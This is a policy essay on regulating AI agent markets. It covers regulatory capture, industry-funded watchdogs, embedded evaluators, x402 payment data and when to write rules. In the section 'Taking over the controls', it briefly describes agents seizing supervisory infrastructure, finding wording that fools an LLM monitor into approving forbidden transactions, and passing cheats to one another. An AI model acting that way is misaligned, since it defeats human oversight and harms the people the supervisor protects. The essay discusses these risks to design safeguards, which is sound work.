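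Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state supervisors were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. Their leniency was real and expensive, but it would fail the last step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that the banks caused it. A national supervisor of agents might similarly be lenient with a large domestic vendor to protect jobs and growth, even if the vendor never asked for leniency.

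### How the power to designate faded

A supervisor of agents would most want to copy the power to designate the most important companies, but that power has almost disappeared in the United States. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's lending arm, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026).

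MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the Council had not considered the cost to the company. The Council appealed, then dropped the appeal after a change of administration. It removed AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018. It had already removed the designation of General Electric's lending arm in 2016, after the company sold more than half of its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing. Designation worked in that case, because the company made itself less dangerous to escape the stricter rules.

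Since then the guidance has changed with the party in the White House. The 2019 version made designation a last resort, the 2023 version removed the main hurdles, and the proposal of March 2026 would restore them. A threat would have to be serious enough to cause "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", whereas under the 2023 standard it is enough that the threat could substantially impair the financial system. The Council would also have to estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble, and weigh the effect of designation on economic growth. After a preliminary review, the company and its regulators would have a chance to fix the problem, normally within 180 days. The proposal would also be harder to reverse than the 2023 framework, because it moves the Council's methods of analysis into a document that the Council has promised not to change without public consultation.

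Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the Treasury secretary the previous summer to repeal the 2023 guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Investment Company Institute, the fund managers' trade body, applauded the change in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, was one of the officials who spoke in favour. He told the meeting that he had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer.

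But the power had fallen out of use before anyone proposed to weaken it again. The 2023 guidance made designation easier, yet the Council still designated nobody. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that two other committees were watching for threats. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

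The Council has not hurried to finish the new guidance either. At its July 2026 meeting, it heard a summary of public comments and was still working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September it discussed other matters and approved its budget for the next fiscal year, which *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) puts at $9.3 million.

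Opponents of the proposal think it would leave the Council able to do little. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which two other campaign groups signed, points out that the Council cannot regulate activities itself and can only make recommendations, which other regulators may ignore. The groups also object to the cost-benefit test, because a company can easily calculate what designation would cost it, but nobody can calculate the value of preventing a crisis. They add that estimating the likelihood of distress would not help much, since Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank both appeared healthy shortly before they failed.

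Defenders of the limits on designation think it is a bad power that always needed them. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said it is extremely difficult to project how one company's distress would affect the financial system, so designation means picking winners and losers. Hill also doubts that rules written for large banks suit insurers or fund managers. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), went further and said designation had been a mistake from the start. The record of failed forecasts gives Hill's argument some force.

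Carpenter and Moss's test does not establish whether capture weakened designation. Industry clearly wanted weaker designation and worked for it. But a judge rescinded MetLife's designation, and voters twice elected a president whose appointees openly opposed this kind of regulation. The test also starts from what the public interest requires, and the two sides disagree about that. Whatever the cause, a supervisor of agents could expect to be weakened in the same ways. A designated model vendor would have good lawyers and strong reasons to sue, while patients whose hospitals might be brought to a halt by the vendor's models would not be parties to the case.

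### What AI companies do

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influenced it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals and neglected others. The interviews record only what these experts believed, and took place before the disputes of 2026.

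American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they dominate the process. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 official proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract every source the comments cited.

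Companies supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

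Companies can also influence officials outside the comment process, by lobbying, testifying to Congress and talking to the press. Tran and colleagues counted what the comments cited but did not measure whether officials followed them. Research on other industries is mixed. Some finds that businesses have an outsized influence on final rules, but an analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A citation count would also leave out the information that would matter most to a supervisor of agents, such as a vendor's internal test results, because the vendor has not published it.

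### An industry-funded watchdog

The most prominent recent plan for an American AI regulator would have the industry pay for it. The plan is based on Finra, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers, is funded by them, and answers to the SEC. A writer in Lawfare proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan in which companies would submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

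Three days later, Bloomberg reported (in an article republished by Claims Journal) that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting the safety standards. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's plan. The watchdog would report to the SEC because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body (Fortune, 2026).

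In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), former officials Nguyen and Tabassi and a colleague compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities before 2008. Finra tries to prevent capture by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. But its critics worry that those representatives develop conflicts of interest over time, so the board's loyalties shift even though its formal balance stays the same.

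The comparison with Finra may also be too generous. Finra oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can offend any one of them without much risk to its income. If five AI companies funded a watchdog equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, and one company's threat to withdraw would be serious unless the law required that company to pay.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more worried about the White House than about the companies. He writes that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, and could dismiss whoever oversaw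 the watchdog. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the plan on the grounds that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for AI. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published an attack on Finra and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

Officials circulated a draft executive order for the plan during the summer, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis still listed the idea among the active proposals that month, in a version where the regulator would report to a Treasury official.

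### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block a risky training run, and a laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

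Sacks is right that a company's request for regulation deserves suspicion, since a leading company may hope that the rules will cost its rivals more. But Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture. Sacks would have to show that the rules would serve the public worse than the alternative. Investors in AI companies also deserve suspicion when they argue for light rules, because they can profit from them.

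A more useful question is how much each measure would burden Anthropic. Placing evaluators inside laboratories would burden it little, because it already has some, so this measure could give it an advantage over rivals without them. But a government could use the power to block training against Anthropic's own next model, so a company that wanted only to hold back its competitors would be taking a large risk by asking for it. Who gained would depend on the details of the law, such as whether an official had to publish reasons for blocking one company's training and allowing another's.

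### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks all year. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

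The comparison with bank examiners is apt but not entirely reassuring. Beim's report described the supervisors of New York's largest banks, whose close contact with the banks was part of the problem. METR's staff will eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and depend on them for explanations.

METR's work is easier to scrutinize than a bank examiner's, because outsiders can read its reports and ask why it missed something, while bank examiners' findings are normally secret. But METR has less power. The law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank that ignores their findings can face penalties. Anthropic gives METR its access, and all METR can do with a bad finding is publish it.

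These evaluators also look at one company at a time, which makes their work microprudential. METR works inside two of the leading laboratories, which could help it recognise a flaw that both share if its agreements let it compare what it sees. Nobody has given it the job of monitoring the agents that other companies build on those laboratories' models.

### Taking over the controls

Capture usually means that a supervisor does too little. Tomašev and colleagues, who propose agent marketplaces with identity checks, monitoring and circuit breakers, also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might seize the central infrastructure and use it for their own ends.

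Such infrastructure would be worth capturing. Whoever controlled the circuit breakers could halt a competitor's agents on the busiest shopping day of the year and claim it was a precaution. A government could use the identity system to cut off a newspaper's agents. An attacker could use a register of shared dependencies to choose which model to attack first. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Bank supervisors hold secrets too, but they cannot instantly stop all of a country's payments.

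Agents might be able to capture the supervisor without breaking in. A supervisor would need automated tools to monitor millions of transactions, and the obvious choice would be one of the leading models. If the monitor ran on the same model as most of the agents it watched, one flaw could affect them all, which is the kind of common exposure the supervisor was set up to detect. An agent that found wording that made the monitor approve a forbidden transaction could pass it on to others, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat once the software had accepted it. The supervisor could reduce this danger by running its monitors on several models, at some extra cost.

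### Testing the remedies

Having several overseers makes it harder to capture all of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one overseer is captured, and that a captured overseer will order halts to suit its captor and refuse halts that would hurt it. The arrangement that works best depends on which mistake is worse:

| Who can order a halt | Chance that a captor can force a halt | Chance that a captor can block a halt |
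|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two acting together | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last arrangement cuts both risks by about 85%, but only if the capture of one overseer doesn't make the capture of the others more likely. Three bodies that hire from the same laboratories and read the same vendor's reports might all go wrong together. Two bodies also need time to agree, which matters if a failure spreads in minutes.

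The American banking system has long had several supervisors, with mixed results. When federal and state supervisors took turns examining a bank, the federal supervisors could correct lenient state ratings. But some banks could choose their supervisor by changing their type of licence. In 2007 Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a weak agency that Congress abolished after the financial crisis. Having several supervisors is therefore safer when the company cannot choose among them.

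Rotation is a common way to keep supervisors from adopting the outlook of the firms they oversee. American regulators regularly replace the examiner in charge of a large bank, and the law bars a senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. But if deference can set in within three weeks, a change every few years comes too late. Rotation also loses the knowledge examiners have built up, and Nguyen and colleagues describe people who can test advanced models as the scarcest resource. They would make evaluation a profession with stable careers and rules against conflicts of interest, so that fewer evaluators treat it as a step towards a job at a laboratory.

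Publishing data lets outsiders check the supervisor. Tran and colleagues could test the fear of information capture because the comments were public records. A supervisor of agents could publish every halt it ordered, every meeting with a vendor and every request for data that a vendor refused, without revealing anything an attacker could use. But published ratings are hard to compare if the rating method changes. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve rated about 80% of the largest banks as well managed, far more than in 2024. The Federal Reserve had revised its rating system in the meantime, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the banks had improved. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that two other bank regulators told their examiners in August to concentrate on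 material financial risks. That may remove pointless paperwork, or examiners may find fewer problems because they are looking for fewer.

Outside funding has the best experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to reduce their pollution. The evidence is limited because the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid,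 and because measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model.

Accounting offers a larger-scale precedent. Gadinis recounts that the body setting international accounting standards was effectively an accountants' club from 1973 until the SEC refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 its board became independent, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The reform happened because the SEC withheld recognition that the accountants wanted. A government could use access to its market in the same way with AI companies.

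Nguyen and colleagues would apply the same idea to each function separately. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Any funding agreement would also commit a company to providing several years of access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not withdraw the money or the access without breaking the agreement. Preventing whoever pays from choosing the examiner is probably the most valuable part of this, and a compulsory levy on vendors would achieve it without drawing on the public budget.

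### Who gains from having no supervisor

The capture objection is often an argument for leaving things as they are, which is also what some companies want. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens or removes regulation instead of turning it into a barrier against competitors. No regulation and weak regulation were among the outcomes that most worried Wei's experts.

Without a supervisor, a vendor whose model runs 70% of hospital booking agents would be better off and would not need to capture anybody. It would decide for itself how carefully to test an update, and it could keep adding customers without paying for the larger failure that each one makes possible.

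To argue from capture against creating a supervisor, critics would have to show that a captured supervisor would be worse than none. The bank studies do not show this. Agarwal and colleagues compared lenient supervisors with strict ones, not with the absence of supervision, and their results favour the strict. The risk that a captor would misuse the circuit breakers is a stronger reason for caution, since a supervisor without the power to halt agents would avoid it. A supervisor that began with only a register and the power to limit dependence on one model would give a captor much less to use.

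## Whether agent markets are too young for rules

Even an honest supervisor could write its rules too soon. Companies are still working out how agents should identify themselves, pay and talk to each other, so a rule written today might fix in place a design that nobody would choose in two years. But if the supervisor waits until the dangers are plain, thousands of businesses may already depend on whatever causes them.

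David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

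The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of regulation, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators did not have to understand a new factory process to know what its smoke would do. They took much longer to act on newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the damage to the ozone layer from chemicals once thought harmless. Regulators also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where accidents were hard to predict but a limited number of competent organisations could build in several layers of protection.

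By this standard, some rules for agents need not wait, such as rules on bad updates to a shared model. That kind of failure is familiar, and it would come from one of a few vendors. Cheating that spreads because software has accepted one agent's cheat is much newer, so a detailed rule against it would be mostly guesswork.

The same article warns that the names of some technologies, including AI, cover so many activities that a rule that uses the name may apply to the wrong ones. The term "agent markets" has the same problem.

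### What exists at the end of 2026

People use the term "agent markets" for at least four things: agents that work inside one firm, personal agents that buy from ordinary shops, agents that pay other software for services, and open markets where agents with different owners find each other and make deals.

Agents inside firms are hard for outsiders to count because they work on company systems that leave no public record. The Financial Stability Board already treats them as a present concern. In June 2026 it proposed non-binding practices for financial firms, including adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). In one of its case studies, an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and an analyst has to approve each one before it takes effect. An agent like this does not take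 part in any market, but it still adds to firms' common exposure if other firms' agents run on the same model.

Personal agents have spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. In December OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases.

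It is less clear how much these agents buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shopping sites rose 91% in a year, but that figure counts visits rather than purchases, and some of the visitors are people who followed a chatbot's link and bought things themselves. The fraud-prevention company Forter found that Muse placed 53% of the orders made by AI agents, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The total number of those orders could be very small. Still, if one company's agent places half of them, a common exposure has formed before the market has grown.

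The best data on agents that pay other software come from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests something from a website, such as data, and the site replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. No person has to approve the purchase, which can cost less than a cent.

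*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count of these payments by the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. The running total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

The amount of money is tiny. Tokenization Systems, a research programme on digital assets, measured x402 payments on the three blockchains that carry nearly all of them. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, puts the total for May 2026 at $940,323 across 8.87 million payments. American shoppers spent that much online in just over three seconds at the peak of Cyber Monday.

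Open markets of agents barely exist. In November, rival AI companies were still drafting common protocols for communication between agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). At least four standards for agent payments are in development or use, backed by companies including Google, OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase. Tokenization Systems cites investment data showing that founders started 81 companies for agent payments in 2025 and 466 in the first five months of 2026, 96% of them still at the earliest stage of funding. The objection that it is too early for rules is most convincing here, since many of these companies and perhaps some of the standards will soon disappear.

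### Why payment counts mislead

A blockchain records an x402 payment the same way whether it comes from an agent, a simple script that runs every hour, or a company testing its own service. A running total of 138 million payments therefore doesn't show how many were made by agents, which weakens it as evidence that the market already needs a supervisor.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to separate them for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half of the money.

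Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the payer to keep this up for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. The agents' share was 7.5% (about $1.9 million in sixteen months) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one. Both figures could be too low, because the tests exclude agents that buy the same thing at the same price every day, as a script would.

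Payment counts are easy to inflate because each payment costs almost nothing. One facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per transaction, so someone with two wallets could send the same cent back and forth a million times for $1,000. Subsidies make it cheaper still. Tokenization Systems found that 5.04 million of the payments in May, 57% of the total, came from just 35 wallets on the Polygon blockchain, where a public programme refunded network fees. Those wallets averaged about 144,000 payments each that month, compared with 27 per buyer on Base. The programme was open and nobody has alleged any wrongdoing, but payments from 35 wallets do not show that the market has many users.

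Other attempts to clean the data also find less genuine activity than reported. The data company Artemis looks for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to simulate activity. The research firm Four Pillars reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, an investor in the field, gives three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million found on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after removing wash trades.

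Value is a better measure than the number of payments, though people can fake it too. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* gives Artemis's figures for May 2026 as 2.89 million payments worth $1.19 million. Tokenization Systems counted three times as many payments, but their total value was only about a fifth lower.

Some of the growth is probably real. Chainalysis found that the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of the active wallets it studied received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier, which suggests that developers use them for routine work. But scripts also need regular funding, and Hodge found that the number of agents peaked in mid-2026 and then fell.

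These payments total $1 million a month, so a failure confined to them could do little damage today. That is an argument for waiting, but there is also an argument for acting while the market is small. On Base, one facilitator handled 76% of the payments in May and another handled 57% of their value. The facilitators need no licence, and nobody involved in a payment has authority to reverse it. Adding a way to recover mistaken payments would be much easier now than after large companies had built their purchasing systems around payments that are final.

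### The timing argument in numbers

Suppose a regulator can write a rule against cascades, meaning failures that spread from agent to agent, now or in a year. A rule written now has a 0.4 probability of fitting the market that develops. If it fits, it prevents a cascade that would do 100 units of harm. If it doesn't, it prevents nothing and wastes effort equivalent to 10 units. If the regulator waits a year, it learns enough to write a rule that fits.

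Let q be the chance of a cascade during that year. On average, acting now prevents 0.4 × 100q = 40q of damage and wastes 0.6 × 10 = 6. It is better than waiting only if

40q > 6, or q > 0.15.

The yearly chance of a cascade therefore has to be above 15%. Suppose lawmakers add a sunset clause, under which the rule expires on a set date unless they renew it. Companies would be subject to a bad rule for less time, so its cost might fall from 10 to 4. The expected waste would be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the threshold would fall to 6%. Banking crises begin in roughly 4% of years in a typical country. If cascades among agents were as rare, waiting would still be better, even with the sunset clause.

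But the threshold depends heavily on how likely the rule is to fit:

| Chance that a rule written now fits | Threshold if a misfit costs 10 | Threshold if a misfit costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 16% |
| 40% | 15% | 6% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 1% |

A simple rule about a familiar danger, such as requiring hospitals to keep a backup for their booking agent, probably belongs near the bottom of the table, while a detailed code for how agents should negotiate belongs near the top.

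The cost of a cascade matters as much. If it were 10 instead of 100, acting now would not be worthwhile even if a cascade were certain. If it were 1,000, a yearly chance above 1.5% would be enough to justify acting now. The same calculation can therefore favour delaying rules for payments between agents and acting at once on a model that most hospitals use.

The example leaves out the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose that if companies spend another year building without a rule, adapting to the eventual one will cost them an extra 5. If a rule adopted now fits, it also saves that 5, so acting now is worth 0.4 × (100q + 5), and the original threshold falls from 15% to 10%.

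It also assumes that a bad rule does not block a better one. Dickinson doubts this, because American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid revising their rules. If a bad rule blocks a better one for a second year, acting now adds 0.6 × 100q = 60q to that year's expected damage. This is more than the 40q it saved in the first year, so acting now would be worse than waiting, however likely a cascade was. The 6% threshold therefore understates the value of a sunset clause, which makes room for a better rule as well as reducing the cost of a bad one.

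### Slowing the technology instead

In the timing example, agents keep spreading while the regulator waits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers slowing the technology itself while society learns about it. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. A sector that has switched may be unable to go back.

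Let μ be the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. Each quiet year is good news, and the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ starts at 50% and λ is 0.2, the belief falls to 27% after five quiet years and to 12% after ten.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its yearly gain, G, is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck:

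G > μληL,

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back and L is the total future loss if it can't. Suppose G is 4, η is 0.5 and L is 100, and all three stay constant. At the start, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so the sector should wait. After just over two quiet years it falls below 4, and the sector should go ahead.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector. If that is impossible, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Under such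 a policy, agents could book restaurants now but might not be allowed to handle patients' records for several years.

Learning is valuable in both the timing example and this model, but different people bear the consequences of ignorance. Patients and customers face the risk while a regulator delays a rule, whereas companies and their customers lose the benefits if it delays the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same rate no matter how widely it is used. That assumption is doubtful for agents. Laboratory experiments can reveal some dangers early, but if a disaster can happen only when most hospitals depend on one model, ten years without a disaster while few hospitals depend on it are weak evidence of safety. Slower adoption would then limit the damage but also slow the learning.

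Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that holding companies liable for harm after it happens works better than advance restrictions in many situations. That is a good reason not to restrict an agent whose owner can pay for its mistakes. It is a weaker reason not to restrict an update that could stop thousands of companies at once, because lawsuits work less well in that case.

### An early rule and a late one

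In June 2015 New York's financial regulator adopted a licence for companies that store, exchange or transmit virtual currency for customers. Applicants paid $5,000 and had to meet rules on capital, cybersecurity and money laundering. Once licensed, they needed written approval before launching a new product. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers that summer, and by the end of 2017 the regulator had granted only a handful of licences. In 2020 it added a conditional licence that lets a newcomer start by working with a licensed company.

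Critics of early regulation often cite this case, and requiring prior approval of new products does look like a poor fit for a young industry. But the licence also protected people. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had no New York licence, so most New Yorkers could not trade there before it collapsed in 2022. Some of the companies that left may also have been ones that customers were better off without, so the number of departures is a poor measure of whether the rule was a mistake.

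American policy on swaps is the usual example of acting too late. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In a credit default swap, one side pays the other if a borrower defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether the market needed more rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected, and Congress temporarily stopped the commission from acting. In December 2000 a new law exempted most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from oversight by the market regulators.

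The face value of privately traded derivatives, most of them swaps, grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities without holding enough money to cover them, and the government rescued it that September. Congress reversed its decision in 2010 and required companies to report their swaps and settle many of them through central clearing houses.

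Rules on swaps might not have prevented the crisis, which began with bad mortgages, and having a federal supervisor did not stop AIG. But the 2000 law was worse than a decision to wait. A regulator that waits gives up protection now in exchange for a better rule later, whereas the law gave up protection and also took away regulators' power to act later.

New York took five years to soften a rule it introduced early, and Congress took ten years to reverse a decision that delayed rules for too long. A regulator cannot be sure which mistake it is making, so it should give a lot of weight to how easily it could change course.

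### The EU's postponement

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. Paech of the LSE recounts that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the toughest of them, some until 2028.

On one reading, the EU set the deadline too early and sensibly corrected it. Companies needed detailed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards bodies had not finished them. If the EU had enforced the duties anyway, companies would have paid for compliance work that they might have had to redo.

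Paech sees the postponement as a loss of nerve. Financial regulators also hesitated before 2008, and he objects that governments are now rushing to "simplify" untested AI rules. Meanwhile, companies keep deploying systems that the rules will largely exempt. If the number of systems in use doubles every year, a two-year postponement makes the exempt group four times as large. Fewer systems may be exempt in practice, because the Act covers an older system once its design changes significantly, and companies update AI systems often.

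Both readings are partly right. The postponement will have brought better rules if the standards bodies finish their work and the authorities collect evidence about systems already in use, but Paech will have been right if companies simply wait for the next postponement. The episode is a precedent only about timing, because the postponed duties are microprudential.

### Between acting now and waiting

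Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He also thought that many small units left society more choice than a few very large ones. Requiring essential services to keep a second model available would follow this advice.

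Regulators can also require reports before they restrict anything. Waiting improves a rule only if somebody uses the time to learn. Suppose a year of reporting costs 1 and raises the chance that the next rule fits from 0.4 to 0.8, and that the yearly chance of a cascade is 5%. Without the reports, a rule would prevent damage of 2 on average in its first year and waste 6, so the regulator should not adopt it. With them, it would prevent 4 and waste 2, for a gain of 2, twice the cost of the reports.

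Reporting duties may be more urgent than they look, because a regulator that started requiring reports in 2028 might be unable to reconstruct what happened in 2026. Tokenization Systems could measure the x402 market only because each payment appears on a public ledger. The protocol's developers plan a way to settle many payments in one batch, which would remove individual payments from the public record wherever companies adopted it. Even now, the ledger doesn't show what an agent's owner told it to buy or how much the agent was allowed to spend.

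Pilots let regulators test rules on a small scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, argues that a vast agent economy is likely to emerge by accident, closely connected to the human one. It proposes designing markets deliberately instead. High-risk sectors might have to test agents in a closed market before using them elsewhere. Agents could trade in a special currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash inside the market would do less damage outside. No company can create this separation alone, because it depends on what all the others do, which is a reason to start before a closely connected economy becomes entrenched.

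A pilot that runs without trouble does not prove that a full-sized market is safe. In the earlier example, outbreaks died out when each agent had ten links and a compromise had an 8% chance of crossing each link. If agents in the real market had twenty links, each compromised agent would infect 1.6 others on average, and an outbreak could spread to much of the population. A useful pilot would increase the number of links until something went wrong.

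With a sunset clause, companies know exactly when to lobby, and a good rule may lapse because lawmakers are busy with something else. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the supervisor to publish its evidence several months before the expiry date, including what the rule cost and which failures it stopped.

Finally, a law can create powers that start only when a market reaches a certain size, but the effect depends heavily on how size is measured. If a supervisor's powers had started at 5 million payments a month, those 35 subsidised wallets on Polygon would have triggered them by themselves in May 2026. If the threshold had been $10 million a month, the whole x402 market would have reached less than a tenth of it. Hodge makes a similar point about existing financial controls, which are designed for payments of the size and frequency that people make, while agents make very many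 very small ones.

Even a measure based on the value of payments would leave out the hospitals, because their booking agents may never pay for anything. A better measure for hospitals is the share in a region that would have to stop taking bookings if one model failed. Lawmakers could set a threshold for that share now, such as 30%, and until a model reached it, hospitals would only have to report which model they used.

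## Whether compliance costs favour large firms

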